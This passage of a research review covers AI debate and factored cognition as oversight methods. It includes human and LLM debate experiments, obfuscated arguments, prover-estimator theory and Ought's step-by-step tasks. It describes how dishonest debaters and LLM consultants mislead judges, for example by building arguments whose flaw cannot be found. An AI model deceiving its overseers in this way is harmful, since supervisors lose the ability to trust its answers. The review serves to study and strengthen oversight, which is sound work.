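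Even backtracking reproduces only part of what the theory requires. In the proof, the two debaters are copies of each other, so the honest one can predict how the dishonest one will answer. Human opponents could only approximate this by telling each other, outside the debate, what they meant. Barnes sometimes played both sides herself, which gave the two debaters the same knowledge but meant that the liar could never know something the honest debater did not.

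### Further repairs

When Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported on the work again in December 2020, the rules had grown further.

| What went wrong | What the team changed |
|---|---|
| Every claim was true, but together they misled | Each round included the question of which answer the claims supported, and the debate could move to that question |
| The liar kept returning to the same question, so the debate never ended | A debater had to give up a little of their score to choose the next topic |
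| The liar claimed 99.99% certainty where 98% was right, and so looked better 98% of the time | Debaters scored points for accurate probabilities instead of for winning |
| Debaters argued about what the physics problem meant | Someone who could not see the debate ruled on the wording |
| Judges were inattentive | Judges had to pass a test of critical reasoning, and to get at least one easy physics problem wrong |

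Barnes and Christiano thought that disputes over the wording of the problem came mostly from the experimental set-up, so solving them teaches us little about AI debaters. Charging debaters to choose the topic is more relevant, because AI debaters would follow the same rule. An honest debater who knows where the opponent's mistake is can pay several times to steer towards it and recover the cost by winning, whereas a dishonest debater facing a sound argument would pay without finding a mistake.

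This reasoning takes for granted that the honest debater knows where the mistake is.

### Arguments too large to search

Barnes had already met a case where the honest debater did not know how to rebut the liar. She was playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was sure that, ignoring friction, it squirts equally far from both, because otherwise somebody could build a perpetual motion machine. As the liar, she used Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid moves faster, to argue that one pipe had the higher pressure and would squirt further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure that this argument was wrong but could not find the error.

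A judge might have found the point about perpetual motion more convincing and chosen correctly. But debate is meant to spare judges from weighing one large argument against another, because they cannot do that in subjects they do not understand.

Barnes and Christiano called arguments like this *obfuscated*, meaning that both debaters know the conclusion is wrong but neither can find the faulty step. They illustrated the problem with RSA-2048, a number more than 600 digits long that is the product of two primes. Nobody has a practical way to find those primes, although a quick test shows that the number is not prime. Suppose the question is whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater says yes and gives a proof that the test is reliable. The liar says no, picks some number X, and claims both that there is no prime factor below X and that there is none above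 it.

The liar splits a range in two and claims that neither half contains a factor of the number. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without finding out where a factor lies, and doing that in every round would mean factoring the number. The honest debater can therefore only guess, and the liar splits the chosen half in two again. The liar can also make the same accusation against the honest debater's proof, that it contains a mistake nobody can locate.

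Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat debate. The judge could probably learn that a mistake in a short proof is much easier to find than a factor of a huge number, so failing to find a mistake is stronger evidence that there isn't one. They worried more about a general method for making such arguments. The liar looks for a claim that is about 50% likely to be true and, if true, would support the wrong answer. The liar then asserts the claim and the inference from it, and defends each in the same way.

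The method works exactly in formal logic. Suppose *F* is the false conclusion and *A* is a statement with an even chance of being true. The liar asserts *A*, and also that *A* implies *F*. The implication is false if *A* is true and true if *A* is false, so exactly one of the two assertions is false, and the debaters don't know which. Dividing each assertion again gives four, with only one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, and an honest debater who has to guess at every step has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false one.

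As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could construct arguments of this kind for every physics question they had studied, and a judge could not tell them from honest ones. Honest arguments were also long and fragile. The researchers wrote out two for comparison, and each had about 30 steps when it was less than half complete. An error in any one of many steps could undermine the whole argument. At the ends of the branches, the honest and dishonest debaters disagreed at most over whether a statement was about 100% or 96% certain. Judges often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which the researchers thought was probably unreasonable.

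A reader of the post asked whether the team had shown the dishonest arguments to other experts to see if they could find the flaws, which the team had not done systematically. A few months later, Barnes told Filan that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that liars can do this, and that her pessimism came largely from looking over the examples. She thought a liar might need practice to become good at it.

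Irving and others had pointed out years earlier, on theoretical grounds, that the best move in a debate might be too hard to compute. The human debates showed that a liar could create such situations in ordinary language, on ordinary physics questions.

### Why the researchers turned away from human debates

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a debate can establish a long argument in two cases: when the argument is small enough for the debaters to find a single flaw by searching, and when it is robust enough to stay correct unless it contains many flaws. They believed that many important decisions lack an argument of either kind.

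One reason is that experts rely on intuitions they can't explain. A physicist may feel that calculating with energy will be simpler than calculating with forces, because it was simpler in many earlier problems. A model likewise learns habits that worked on its training data, and it could not justify one of them in a debate without going back through that data. Barnes and Christiano therefore wanted to find either a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably locate flaws, or grounds for trusting what models learn from data without debating each case.

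They thought machine-learning experiments or theory would probably be better than further human experiments for studying whether people can trust what models learn. A person playing a model brings intuitions from a human education, so no number of debates between people will show which habits a model acquires in training or when those habits fail.

### Prover-estimator debate

Theorists took up the search for a restricted class of arguments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. One AI system, the *prover*, splits its answer into smaller claims. The other, the *estimator*, only estimates how likely each one is to be true. The prover must then choose a claim and say whether the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with that claim until they reach one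 small enough for a person to judge.

Suppose the prover claims that RSA-2048 is prime. It divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each contains no factor. The estimator knows that at least one of these claims is false, but not which, so it gives each a 10% chance of being false. The prover then has to point to an error in these estimates, but it does not know where the factors are either. Whichever range it chooses probably contains no factor, so the estimate is off by only a tenth. After the prover divides that range again, the error is about a hundredth. The prover's reward is proportional to the error, so it earns almost nothing from the obfuscated argument.

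The main theorem shows that an honest prover can win against any estimator if it can answer all the smaller claims and its argument is *stable*. It also shows that for any dishonest prover, whether or not the argument is stable, there is an estimator that wins on average over many questions, using computing effort comparable to the prover's. However, the estimator's effort rises exponentially with the number of claims at each step, so the prover has to divide its argument into a few claims at a time.

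Because the estimator can win by doubting everything a little, and can do the same to a sound argument, arguments need to be stable. Suppose that each of the smaller answers has at most a probability ε of being wrong. An argument is ρ-stable if the probability that these errors change its conclusion is never more than ρ × ε. A smaller ρ means that the conclusion depends less on any one answer.

If two thirds of published studies find a drug effective, the claim that most do becomes false only when a quarter of those favourable studies turn out to be wrong, and ρ is 4. If 50 out of 99 studies are favourable, a single error among them makes the claim false, and ρ is 50. If an argument has 99 steps and every one has to hold, ρ is 99, the highest value possible for 99 claims, and the protocol has no advantage over checking the entire argument. Many of the honest physics arguments that Barnes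 and Christiano wrote out were closer to this kind, so the protocol helps least with the sort of argument that exposed the problem.

The 2025 version of the proof had an error in its definition of stability. Three authors who joined later found and corrected the error, and the revised paper is dated July 2026.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, reach the same class of stable arguments with a simpler game. The first debater divides a claim into smaller ones and says which of them are true. If the second debater shows that the conclusion depends too delicately on these answers, the first debater loses. Otherwise, the second debater picks one of the smaller claims, and the debate continues there. In the drug example, if the claim about the literature is false, at least a quarter of the studies that the first debater calls favourable are not. A second debater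 who picks one of those studies at random therefore catches the lie at least a quarter of the time.

In general the chance is at least 1/ρ at each level, so catching a lie hidden *d* levels down takes on the order of ρ<sup>*d*</sup> attempts. With ρ = 4, three levels and 99 claims at each division, that is 64 attempts, or a modest multiple of that for near-certainty. A full check would cover 970,299 claims.

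In the new game, honesty is the best strategy on every question, whereas the earlier theorem covered only the average. Honesty is best whatever the opponent does, while the estimator in the earlier protocol has to adapt to the particular prover it faces. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgment only to answer separate questions. Avoiding the stability requirement would therefore require some assumption about how people reach their judgments, which theoretical work on debate has so far left out.

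Both papers are purely mathematical and model the judge as a source of correct answers to small questions. Their theorems do not show whether a real judge answers correctly, which the human debates were meant to test.

### How often the failures occur

Barnes and colleagues gave up statistical comparison with baselines, so their debates can't show how often a liar wins or how much cross-examination lowers that rate. They report that cross-examination seemed to help in several examples, but they chose those examples while designing the rule. Measuring such effects requires experiments with comparison conditions, such as those in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023).

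A single case was enough reason to change the rules. The liar who switched between two meanings of "the iceberg" showed that the trick is possible, and a debater trained to win will repeat any trick that works, however rarely people think of it. The evidence for obfuscated arguments is less certain. Cryptographers have good reason to believe that nobody can factor RSA-2048, but Barnes and Christiano expected debate to cope with that example. They thought debate could not cope with the physics arguments, but the evidence that the flaw in those arguments is hard to find is that the people who wrote them could see no easy way to find it.

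## Controlled debate experiments with human debaters, then with models

In 2022, researchers at New York University began to measure how much debate helps a judge compared with other kinds of help, or with none. Instead of physics problems, they used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Skimming a story is often not enough to answer the questions, but people who read it carefully usually can. The experimenters could therefore create an expert by giving someone a story and enough time to read it.

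### Written arguments that did not help

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to argue for one of two answers to each question. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and came with one to three excerpts from the story. Writers earned a 10-cent bonus when a judge chose a correct answer they had defended and a 50-cent bonus when the answer was incorrect, because incorrect answers are harder to defend.

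The judges were 194 Mechanical Turk workers, who could look at the story but had only 90 seconds to answer. In some tasks they had only the story, in others they also had excerpts for both answers, and in the rest they had the excerpts and the arguments. The results cover three groups of questions, which differ in how the team picked the wrong answer. Across the groups, judges' accuracy ranged from 62.5% to 70.2% with the story alone and from 72.3% to 74.0% with the excerpts. Adding the arguments lowered accuracy in every group, to between 67.7% and 71.7%. Of 91 judges surveyed, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading.

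The two arguments in each pair were written independently, so nobody had pointed out the flaws in either. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had writers add a counter-argument to each one. They also tried out 32 judges, kept the better half, and gave them five minutes for each judgment. Judges who saw only the story and the excerpts were right 74.8% of the time, compared with 72.8% for those who also read the arguments and 72.2% for those who read the counter-arguments as well. When the team changed the scoring so that judges did best to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure, about 13% of answers were wrong with or without arguments. None of the differences between judges with and without arguments was statistically significant.

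The arguments were not obviously bad, since two people graded a sample of them and gave an average score above 7 out of 10. But the judges had the story in front of them and were already right three times out of four, so they had little need to rely on the arguments. Someone supervising an AGI-level system would often have to rely on them.

### Debates about a story the judge could not read

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues at the same university did not let the judge read any of the story. Their 19 participants served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument for six years. The team chose questions that most people had answered wrongly after 45 seconds with the story but everyone had answered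 correctly with unlimited time.

The judge read the question and the two answers and stated how likely each was to be correct. Two debaters, who had read the story and been assigned one answer each, then wrote opening statements at the same time. After that they took turns, and between rounds the judge could ask questions or tell them what still needed explaining. Dishonest debaters often took longer to write, so the judge saw neither speech until both were ready.

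Speeches were limited to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters quoted from the story. The software highlighted word-for-word quotations in yellow, so debaters couldn't pass off invented lines as quotations, though they could still misdescribe the story.

In consultancy, the judge heard from a single consultant, who was equally likely to be assigned the right or the wrong answer. The consultant could write twice as much per round as each debater, so the judge had the same amount to read in both formats.

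After each round, the judge either stopped or paid a small penalty to continue. The judge's score was

*S* = log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Suppose a judge continues twice and ends up 80% sure of answer A. If A is correct, the score is log₂ 0.8 − 0.10, or about −0.42. If B is correct, it is log₂ 0.2 − 0.10, or about −2.42. A judge who really is right 80% of the time in such cases will average about −0.82. Claiming to be 95% sure would lower the average to about −1.02, so judges do best by reporting what they believe.

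The judge's score included a penalty for length because an endless debate would eventually reveal the whole story, and the judge would then know as much as the debaters. The penalty was small enough that a judge who was 90% sure should continue if they expected another round to make them 92% sure. Each debater's score was log₂ of the probability that the judge gave to their answer. Debaters had no length penalty, since it would have given a losing debater a reason to lose quickly.

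The team first ran both formats with human debaters, then replaced them with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Humans judged every session.

| Format | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | New quotation per round (characters) | Judge's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 | −1.20 |
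| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 | −1.16 |

With human debaters, judges were right 84% of the time in debate and 74% in consultancy. Some of the questions were ambiguous or had a doubtful answer key, and the team estimated that even someone who had read the story would have been right only about 92.5% of the time. Debaters revealed 3.5% of the story on average. In all three formats other than human debate, judges' average score was worse than the −1 they would have received by calling the question a coin toss at the outset and stopping.

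The ten-point difference is uncertain. If the two formats were equally good, a difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time, but that calculation treats every session as independent, and several sessions often shared a story or a question. The team also began collecting debates in February 2023 but did not devise consultancy until June, and by then some participants had changed. With an adjustment for differences between judges, the result was only just significant (*p* = 0.049). Judges' accuracy also varied a great deal, so a different set of judges could easily have produced a different figure. The best two were right in all 36 human debates they judged, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time.

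### The errors and the forecast

Michael and colleagues labelled the causes of failure in the human sessions where the judge chose the wrong answer, sometimes giving several for one session. In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater did not make good use of the evidence in the story. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge did not get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. Each format had only about two dozen failures, so each percentage represents about a dozen cases.

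From these results, the team expected debate to become more accurate as AI systems improve, and consultancy less accurate. A more capable honest debater would find the passage that the student had missed, whereas a more capable dishonest consultant would be better at keeping such a passage from the judge. A better consultant would also be more convincing when telling the truth, but there was less room for improvement there, because judges already believed most honest consultants, while dishonest ones deceived them only 40% of the time.

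The forecast for debate is incomplete because it rests only on the debates that the liar won. Those debates can show what the honest side should have done, but not what the dishonest side missed, since a liar who overlooked a winning lie will usually have lost, and that debate counts among the 84% that ended correctly. The team acknowledged that dishonest debaters would improve as well and that their mistakes are hard to find, because finding one requires thinking up a better lie and then guessing whether the honest debater could have answered it. The error analysis therefore shows how to improve *h* but gives little information about *d*, and *V* depends on both.

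Some errors had little to do with the debaters. In a third of the failed debates, the judge stopped after a single round or immediately after changing their mind, so nobody had the chance to reply. Making judges wait one more round might prevent many of these errors, however skilled the debaters are.

### GPT-4 in the debaters' place

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges were right 78% of the time in debate and 80% in consultancy, and the difference was not significant.

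One reason was that GPT-4 lied badly. When it was the consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time if it argued for the right one. A clumsy lie is strong evidence that the consultant is arguing for the wrong answer, but judges can never quite rule out that an honest consultant is lying. GPT-4 was also a poor debater. In its debates, 35% of the quoted material repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% in human debates. On a scale of 1 to 5, judges rated its engagement with the opponent's arguments 1.6, compared with 2.5 for human debaters.

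Michael and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was probably not yet as good as humans at deceiving or arguing. They added that its training to be helpful and honest might have made it a worse liar, and that they might not have worked hard enough on its instructions. If they had tested only GPT-4, they would have had no reason to prefer debate. University debaters were a better stand-in for skilled AI debaters than the best AI they had.

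"Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts" also treats the results from GPT-4 and from people as a trend. Judges were more accurate with people than with GPT-4 in debate (84% against 78%) and less accurate in consultancy (74% against 80%), as the error analysis predicts. But neither GPT-4 result differed significantly from the human results, and people differ from GPT-4 in much more than debating skill. A proper test needs debaters of the same kind at several levels of skill.

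### Models that could debate

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran such a test in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They used science-fiction stories from the same collection and again hid them from the judge, but all their debaters were language models. To make a debater more persuasive, they had it draft each argument up to 16 times and used another model, which could not see the story, to pick the draft most likely to convince a judge.

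With the strongest debaters, human judges were right 88% of the time in debate and 78% in consultancy. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time, so even consultancy, where the adviser lies half the time, helped. Model judges did worse than people in both formats, with 76% in debate and 54% in consultancy.

The prediction that debate would beat consultancy once models argued well enough therefore held. To test the prediction about skill, Khan and colleagues ranked 20 debaters in a tournament by how often they persuaded a model judge, GPT-4-Turbo. Each debater then argued against a copy of itself on new questions. The judge was right more often when the debaters were more persuasive, because persuasive debaters had a larger advantage when defending the right answer.

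A smaller check used human judges. They were right less often in debates with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.1, than in any of the trials with GPT-4 models. But their accuracy was about the same with both weaker models, even though the model judge had rated one much more persuasive than the other. People and model judges are evidently persuaded by slightly different things, so the smooth trend from the tournament may not hold in detail for people.

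The evidence that better consultants do more harm comes mostly from the model judge. Choosing among more drafts helped consultants arguing for the wrong answer more than those arguing for the right one, and the judge's accuracy fell. Khan and colleagues suggest this may be because models trained to be honest start out good at defending true answers and bad at defending false ones, so they have more room to improve at defending false ones. If so, the decline partly reflects the models' initial abilities. The judge was also unusually easy to persuade. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a member of the New York University team says that it accepted the consultant's answer about 90% of the time. However, a later study with a better-calibrated judge and debaters trained to win also found that debate produced more accurate judgments as debaters became more skilled.

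Outside the debate experiments, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compares language models and people as persuaders. Both were more persuasive when arguing for the truth, but this advantage was smaller for the models, which were more persuasive overall. The researchers suggest that the advantage may shrink further as AI systems become more persuasive, which would make consultancy worse.

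The causes of error also resembled those in the human debates. Human judges chose wrongly in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. In 67% of the misjudged debates, the honest model had chosen poor quotations. In 74% of the misjudged consultancies, the judge could not get the key evidence from the dishonest model.

### What had changed besides the debaters

The two teams differed in most respects besides their models, so the gap between the 78% from GPT-4's debates in 2023 and the 88% from 2024 may not be due to better models.

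| | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model debaters | GPT-4, one draft | GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 drafts |
| Human debaters | Yes | No |
| Judges | The 19 participants, most of them experienced debaters | 21 hired annotators, selected from 30 |
| End of the debate | When the judge chose | After three rounds |
| Order of speeches | Taking turns after the opening | Both at once in every round |
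| Feedback to judges | After every session | None after training |
| Questions | Hard and requiring context | Also unanimously rated unambiguous |

The fixed number of rounds alone probably favoured debate, because Khan's judges could not stop early. Judges in the earlier experiment had stopped after one round in 25% of the failed debates but only 8% of failed consultancies.

One of Khan's preliminary trials suggests that the set-up mattered at least as much as the model. It used the same version of GPT-4 as the New York team, with a 32,000-token window, and did not select among drafts. In every preliminary trial with GPT-4 models, people who read finished debates were right at least 86% of the time, and debate beat consultancy wherever the team tested both. Weak debating by GPT-4 therefore can't fully explain why the New York team found no difference between debate and consultancy. Better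 instructions, clearer questions, different judges or the fixed rounds must have contributed, and nobody has separated their effects.

Khan's results also help explain why Parrish's arguments had failed. Michael and colleagues had suggested three reasons for their success: debaters had to be ready to defend their claims for as long as the judge wished, the judge could ask questions, and the judge could not see the story. In Khan's experiment, debates always ended after three rounds, and people who could question the debaters were no more accurate than people who read a finished transcript. Debate still worked, so the hidden story is the most likely of the three reasons.

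The value of the debaters' arguments is less clear. In a further test with a model judge, Khan and colleagues removed either the quotations or the arguments. Accuracy fell without the quotations, because a liar could make up another version of the story, but rose without the arguments. Parrish's judges had also done best with excerpts and no arguments. Much of the benefit of debate in these experiments may therefore come from having two opponents choose what the judge reads. The amount quoted does not explain the benefit, since human consultants quoted more per round than human debaters, yet their judges were less accurate.

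A judge also hears both sides in a debate but only one in consultancy, and hearing both would help even if the debaters never replied to each other. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), a model judge was right on 56.7% of hard questions with one consultant, 62.0% when it read a separate consultancy for each answer, and 65.7% in debate. By these figures, more than half of debate's advantage over a single consultant came from hearing both sides.

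Consultancy is also a harsh comparison because the experimenters make the adviser argue for a false answer half the time. Michael and colleagues designed it as a worst case of training from human feedback, and note that an ordinary model may be right more than half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) instead tests *open* consultancy, in which the adviser chooses which answer to defend. An advantage over the harsher version does not show that debate would be better than asking a good model a question and checking its answer carefully.

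### Judges with opinions of their own

The stories were fiction, so judges had no reason to prefer either answer. In 91% of the New York team's sessions, they began between 45% and 55% confident in each answer. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose a subject on which people already disagreed. They recruited 68 judges, half of whom accepted the scientific consensus about COVID-19 and half of whom doubted it. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, cited sources to argue that a factual claim about the disease was true or false. Each debate had three rounds, and judges could ask questions.

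Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. The final ten-point difference is the same size as in the story experiments, though the task and the models were different. Most of it came from judges who accepted the consensus. They ended up 15.2 points more accurate in debate than in consultancy, while the difference among sceptics was 4.7 points and could easily be due to chance.

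GPT-4o was a far more effective dishonest consultant than GPT-4 had been. When judges started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, they kept that answer in only 49.3% of sessions. Across all the sessions that Rahman and colleagues report, judges ended with the right answer about 84% of the time when the consultant was right and about 37% when it was wrong. With GPT-4, judges had done better when the consultant was dishonest than when it was honest. The tasks are too different for a precise comparison, but these results fit the forecast that consultancy becomes more dangerous as models get better at arguing for false answers.

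In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues used a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and hid no text from the judges. The questions concerned little-known developments in science and technology, such as "mirror life" and whether supersonic passenger aircraft had ever flown commercially. The team arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Each person judged only one session, so they could not learn the debaters' habits.

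Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy. The debate judges started well below chance, so they had more room for their 16-point rise, which looks larger than the rises in the earlier experiments. They finished about nine points above the consultancy judges but were still wrong more than two times in five. On related questions that the debate had not covered, accuracy went from 50.6% to 58.4%. Carro and colleagues report this as a benefit that carried over, but the test for the change gave *p* = 1.0, so it is no evidence of a benefit.

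People have thus done better in debate than in consultancy with three generations of model debaters since the first GPT-4 trial, which is good evidence for what the experiments with human debaters had suggested. But accuracy fell from 88% on stories to 70% on COVID-19 claims and 58% on unfamiliar technology, even though the last experiment had the strongest debaters.

### A gap in information or a gap in ability

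In all the story experiments, a person who has not read the story stands in for a supervisor overseeing a system that reasons better than they do. *Empirical Progress on Debate* calls this a convenient proxy for sandwiching, because it is hard to find other tasks that experimenters can repeat many times with people who don't know the answer.

Hiding the text reproduces some of the difficulty, because the judge cannot check everything personally and has to depend on debaters, who can leave out whatever hurts their case. It also lets experimenters use skilled people or the best available model as judges and still leave them unable to answer alone.

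But the judge can understand every sentence of the story as soon as a debater quotes it. In the New York experiment, the same people even served as both judges and debaters, swapping roles between stories. A judge could have closed the gap in knowledge by reading for an hour. In the physics debates, lay judges could see the whole problem and still could not tell which step was wrong. Michael and colleagues saw no serious trouble from obfuscated arguments, and they list several differences from the physics debates that might explain this, including the certified quotations. When a few quotations can settle a question, a dishonest debater has little room to build an argument whose flaw nobody can find.

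They accept that their result may not extend to larger gaps in knowledge or to differences in reasoning and persuasion. They also mention knowledge that no short quotation can convey, such as expert intuition, a problem that had troubled Barnes and Christiano.

Khan and colleagues also tested debaters that were more capable than the judge but had no hidden information. GPT-4 debated general-knowledge questions before Claude 2, a weaker model, and Claude 2 did no better than when it answered alone. They suspected that Claude 2 was too weak to weigh the arguments. When they tried very hard science questions, with GPT-4 on both sides and as the judge, the debaters did not know enough to make a good case. These failures are hard to interpret because the experiment needs expert debaters and a weaker but still competent judge, and the models of the time could not fill both roles. In a review of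 later work, Carro and colleagues report that debate without hidden information has not consistently beaten letting the judge answer directly, and that it helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Their own experiment comes closer, since Claude Opus 4.5 outperforms an ordinary person on many tasks and had no private text. But the judges mostly lacked facts. Someone who does not know whether supersonic airliners carried passengers could look it up in a minute and understand the answer without reasoning any better. To isolate ability, an experiment would have to give judges all the relevant facts and use questions they still could not answer, as the physics debates did, and then compare debate with other kinds of help.

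## People doing the small steps of a divided task

Human debaters fall short of the AI debaters they stand in for, because the finished version of debate requires debaters who know more than any person. Iterated amplification, which answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones, starts with a less capable model, one that can do what a person does in a few minutes and that developers can call a very large number of times. A person is a close substitute for one such call, but experimenters can't afford enough people to replace every call.

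### Why the steps have to be small

*Factored Cognition*, a project page by the research organisation Ought, explains the idea with a thought experiment. Someone has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question. That is enough time to look up facts or do a calculation, but not to learn an unfamiliar field of physics. If this person can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves, each copy also has 15 minutes but works so fast that its answer arrives immediately. If each copy can delegate to 100 more, 10,101 people can work on the question for a total of about 2,500 hours.

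*Factored cognition* means solving a hard task through many small steps, each done by someone who sees little of the whole. Ought wanted to train models to deliberate, and the only concrete method it knew was to record people doing small, explicit tasks with little context. Short tasks are practical because researchers can collect many records of ten minutes' work but very few of ten years' work. A model can learn to imitate the records of short tasks, and developers can then apply it repeatedly.

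The recordings are useful only if small steps add up to good answers, and Ought could test that with people before training anything. Ought (2018) describes two web apps for this. In Mosaic, participants had to work in a tree of questions and sub-questions, while in Relay they could find their own way to divide a task.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

The most detailed results come from *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, in which Ought (2020) divided up the work of checking an argument. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that they were at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, by splitting it into subclaims and supporting each with quotations from the review. Another expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

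Each judge saw a single step and said how likely it was to hold. One judge might read the main claim and its subclaims, and another might read one subclaim and its quotations. No judge saw the review, which could be up to 5,000 characters long. In the simplest arguments, which had no subclaims, judges read 200 characters of supporting quotations and 200 of rebuttal. In the longer ones, judges of the main claim read up to 400 characters of subclaims and 200 of rebuttal. At least four people judged each step, and an argument passed only if every step did.

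Ought analysed 2,722 judgments of 49 arguments, 24 of them for true claims and 25 for false ones.

| What the judges saw | Average steps per argument | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 1 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 1 | 65% |
| The claim with subclaims and quotations, in separate steps | 4.2 | 69% |

These figures overstate the method's accuracy because Ought chose the cut-offs for passing a step after seeing the data, and separately for each row. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance, yet the fitted cut-offs still gave an accuracy of 55%. With subclaims, the procedure accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones, but other cut-offs lowered its accuracy to 59% or 55%. Ought says the results do not show whether adding subclaims made a significant difference.

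Judges also disagreed widely about the same step, and they tended to believe what they read. Even for claims the experts had written to be false, the average judgment was usually above 50%, so averaging over more judges would not have helped. Ought got its best results by relying on the most sceptical judge of each step.

The mistakes show what a judge loses by seeing so little. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", which the reviewer meant as a description of immature adults. The facts that gave away their age were scattered through the review, and no 200-character quotation contained enough of them. In Ought's notation, such a claim *S* has a probability above 0.6 given the quotation *q*, but below 0.1 given *q* and the full text *t*:

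P(*S* | *q*) > 0.6, but P(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1

Nine false arguments passed at one typical cut-off, and in eight of them judges failed to notice that part of the claim had no evidence. The rebutting expert could not point this out, because rebuttals had to be quotations and no quotation shows that something is missing. Twelve arguments for true claims failed at the same cut-off. Mistakes by the experts who wrote them contributed to eight of those failures, and in six the evidence was too indirect for a small tree. For example, a reviewer may spend a paragraph making a film sound good without directly saying that it is.

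Ought concluded that the procedure can catch some invalid arguments but is brittle, and that larger trees and more varied evidence should improve it. The first conclusion is fair, although the experts were Ought employees who knew the purpose of the experiment and chose claims that suited small trees. It is less certain that larger trees would help. They would leave room for scattered evidence, but when every step has to pass, each added step is another chance to reject a true claim. If judges correctly pass a sound step 90% of the time (an invented figure), they would pass a sound four-step argument 66% of the time and a sound 20-step argument 12% of the time.

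### Ten minutes each

In *Solving math problems by relay*, Goldhaber and Evans describe a looser way of dividing work, which Ought tried from September to November 2018. The 103 volunteer programmers worked on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles solved by writing code. One of the simpler puzzles is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player had ten minutes to write notes and code, then handed both to someone who had not seen the problem. This continued until a player computed the right answer.

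The players started 40 problems and solved four, but they worked for only 48 hours in total. At ten minutes a turn, that is 288 turns, or an average of about 72 minutes per problem. One player working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes per problem. Fifteen problems never had more than five players, and many chains stopped before anyone could tell whether they would have succeeded.

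The longest chain is stronger evidence. Forty-one players spent nearly seven hours on one problem and made substantial progress, but a one-line bug remained at the end. The problem was so large that it was hard for anyone to find the bug in ten minutes.

A participant who commented on the write-up recalled sometimes receiving ten pages of notes with no clear next step. In a few cases, reading the problem and the earlier attempts took the entire turn. The participant made the most progress when earlier players had left a small job that didn't require understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

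A simple formula shows why such jobs matter. If a problem needs *w* minutes of useful work, each turn lasts *t* minutes and catching up takes *r* of them, the chain needs

*n* = *w* / (*t* − *r*)

turns. Take a problem that needs 60 minutes of work, with ten-minute turns. If catching up takes two minutes, eight players are enough. If it takes eight minutes, the chain needs 30 players, and if it takes ten, no number of players will do. The notes also grow as the chain gets longer, so *r* rises unless somebody tidies them. Some players did spend their turns on tidying, and others began to cross out or label passages so that the next player would know what to skip.

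Goldhaber and Evans made no rigorous comparison, so they conclude only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person working alone. Goldhaber, who led the project, added in the comments that there was not much to conclude about factored cognition in general, because the choice of problems, the teams or the software could have made the relay less efficient.

The relay also differs from amplification in structure. Each player inherited everything that earlier players had left, whereas a person in an amplification tree receives one sub-question, returns one answer, and doesn't need to know the larger task.

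### How much work a full tree would take

Suppose, as an invented example, that every question splits into three sub-questions and the splitting continues for ten levels. This produces 3¹⁰ = 59,049 final questions. At ten minutes each, they would take one person about 9,840 hours, or roughly five years of full-time work. Splitting the 29,524 questions above them and combining the answers, also at ten minutes per question, would add about 4,920 hours.

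| Levels | Final questions | Hours on final questions | Hours on the whole tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 81 | 13.5 | 20 |
| 5 | 243 | 40.5 | 61 |
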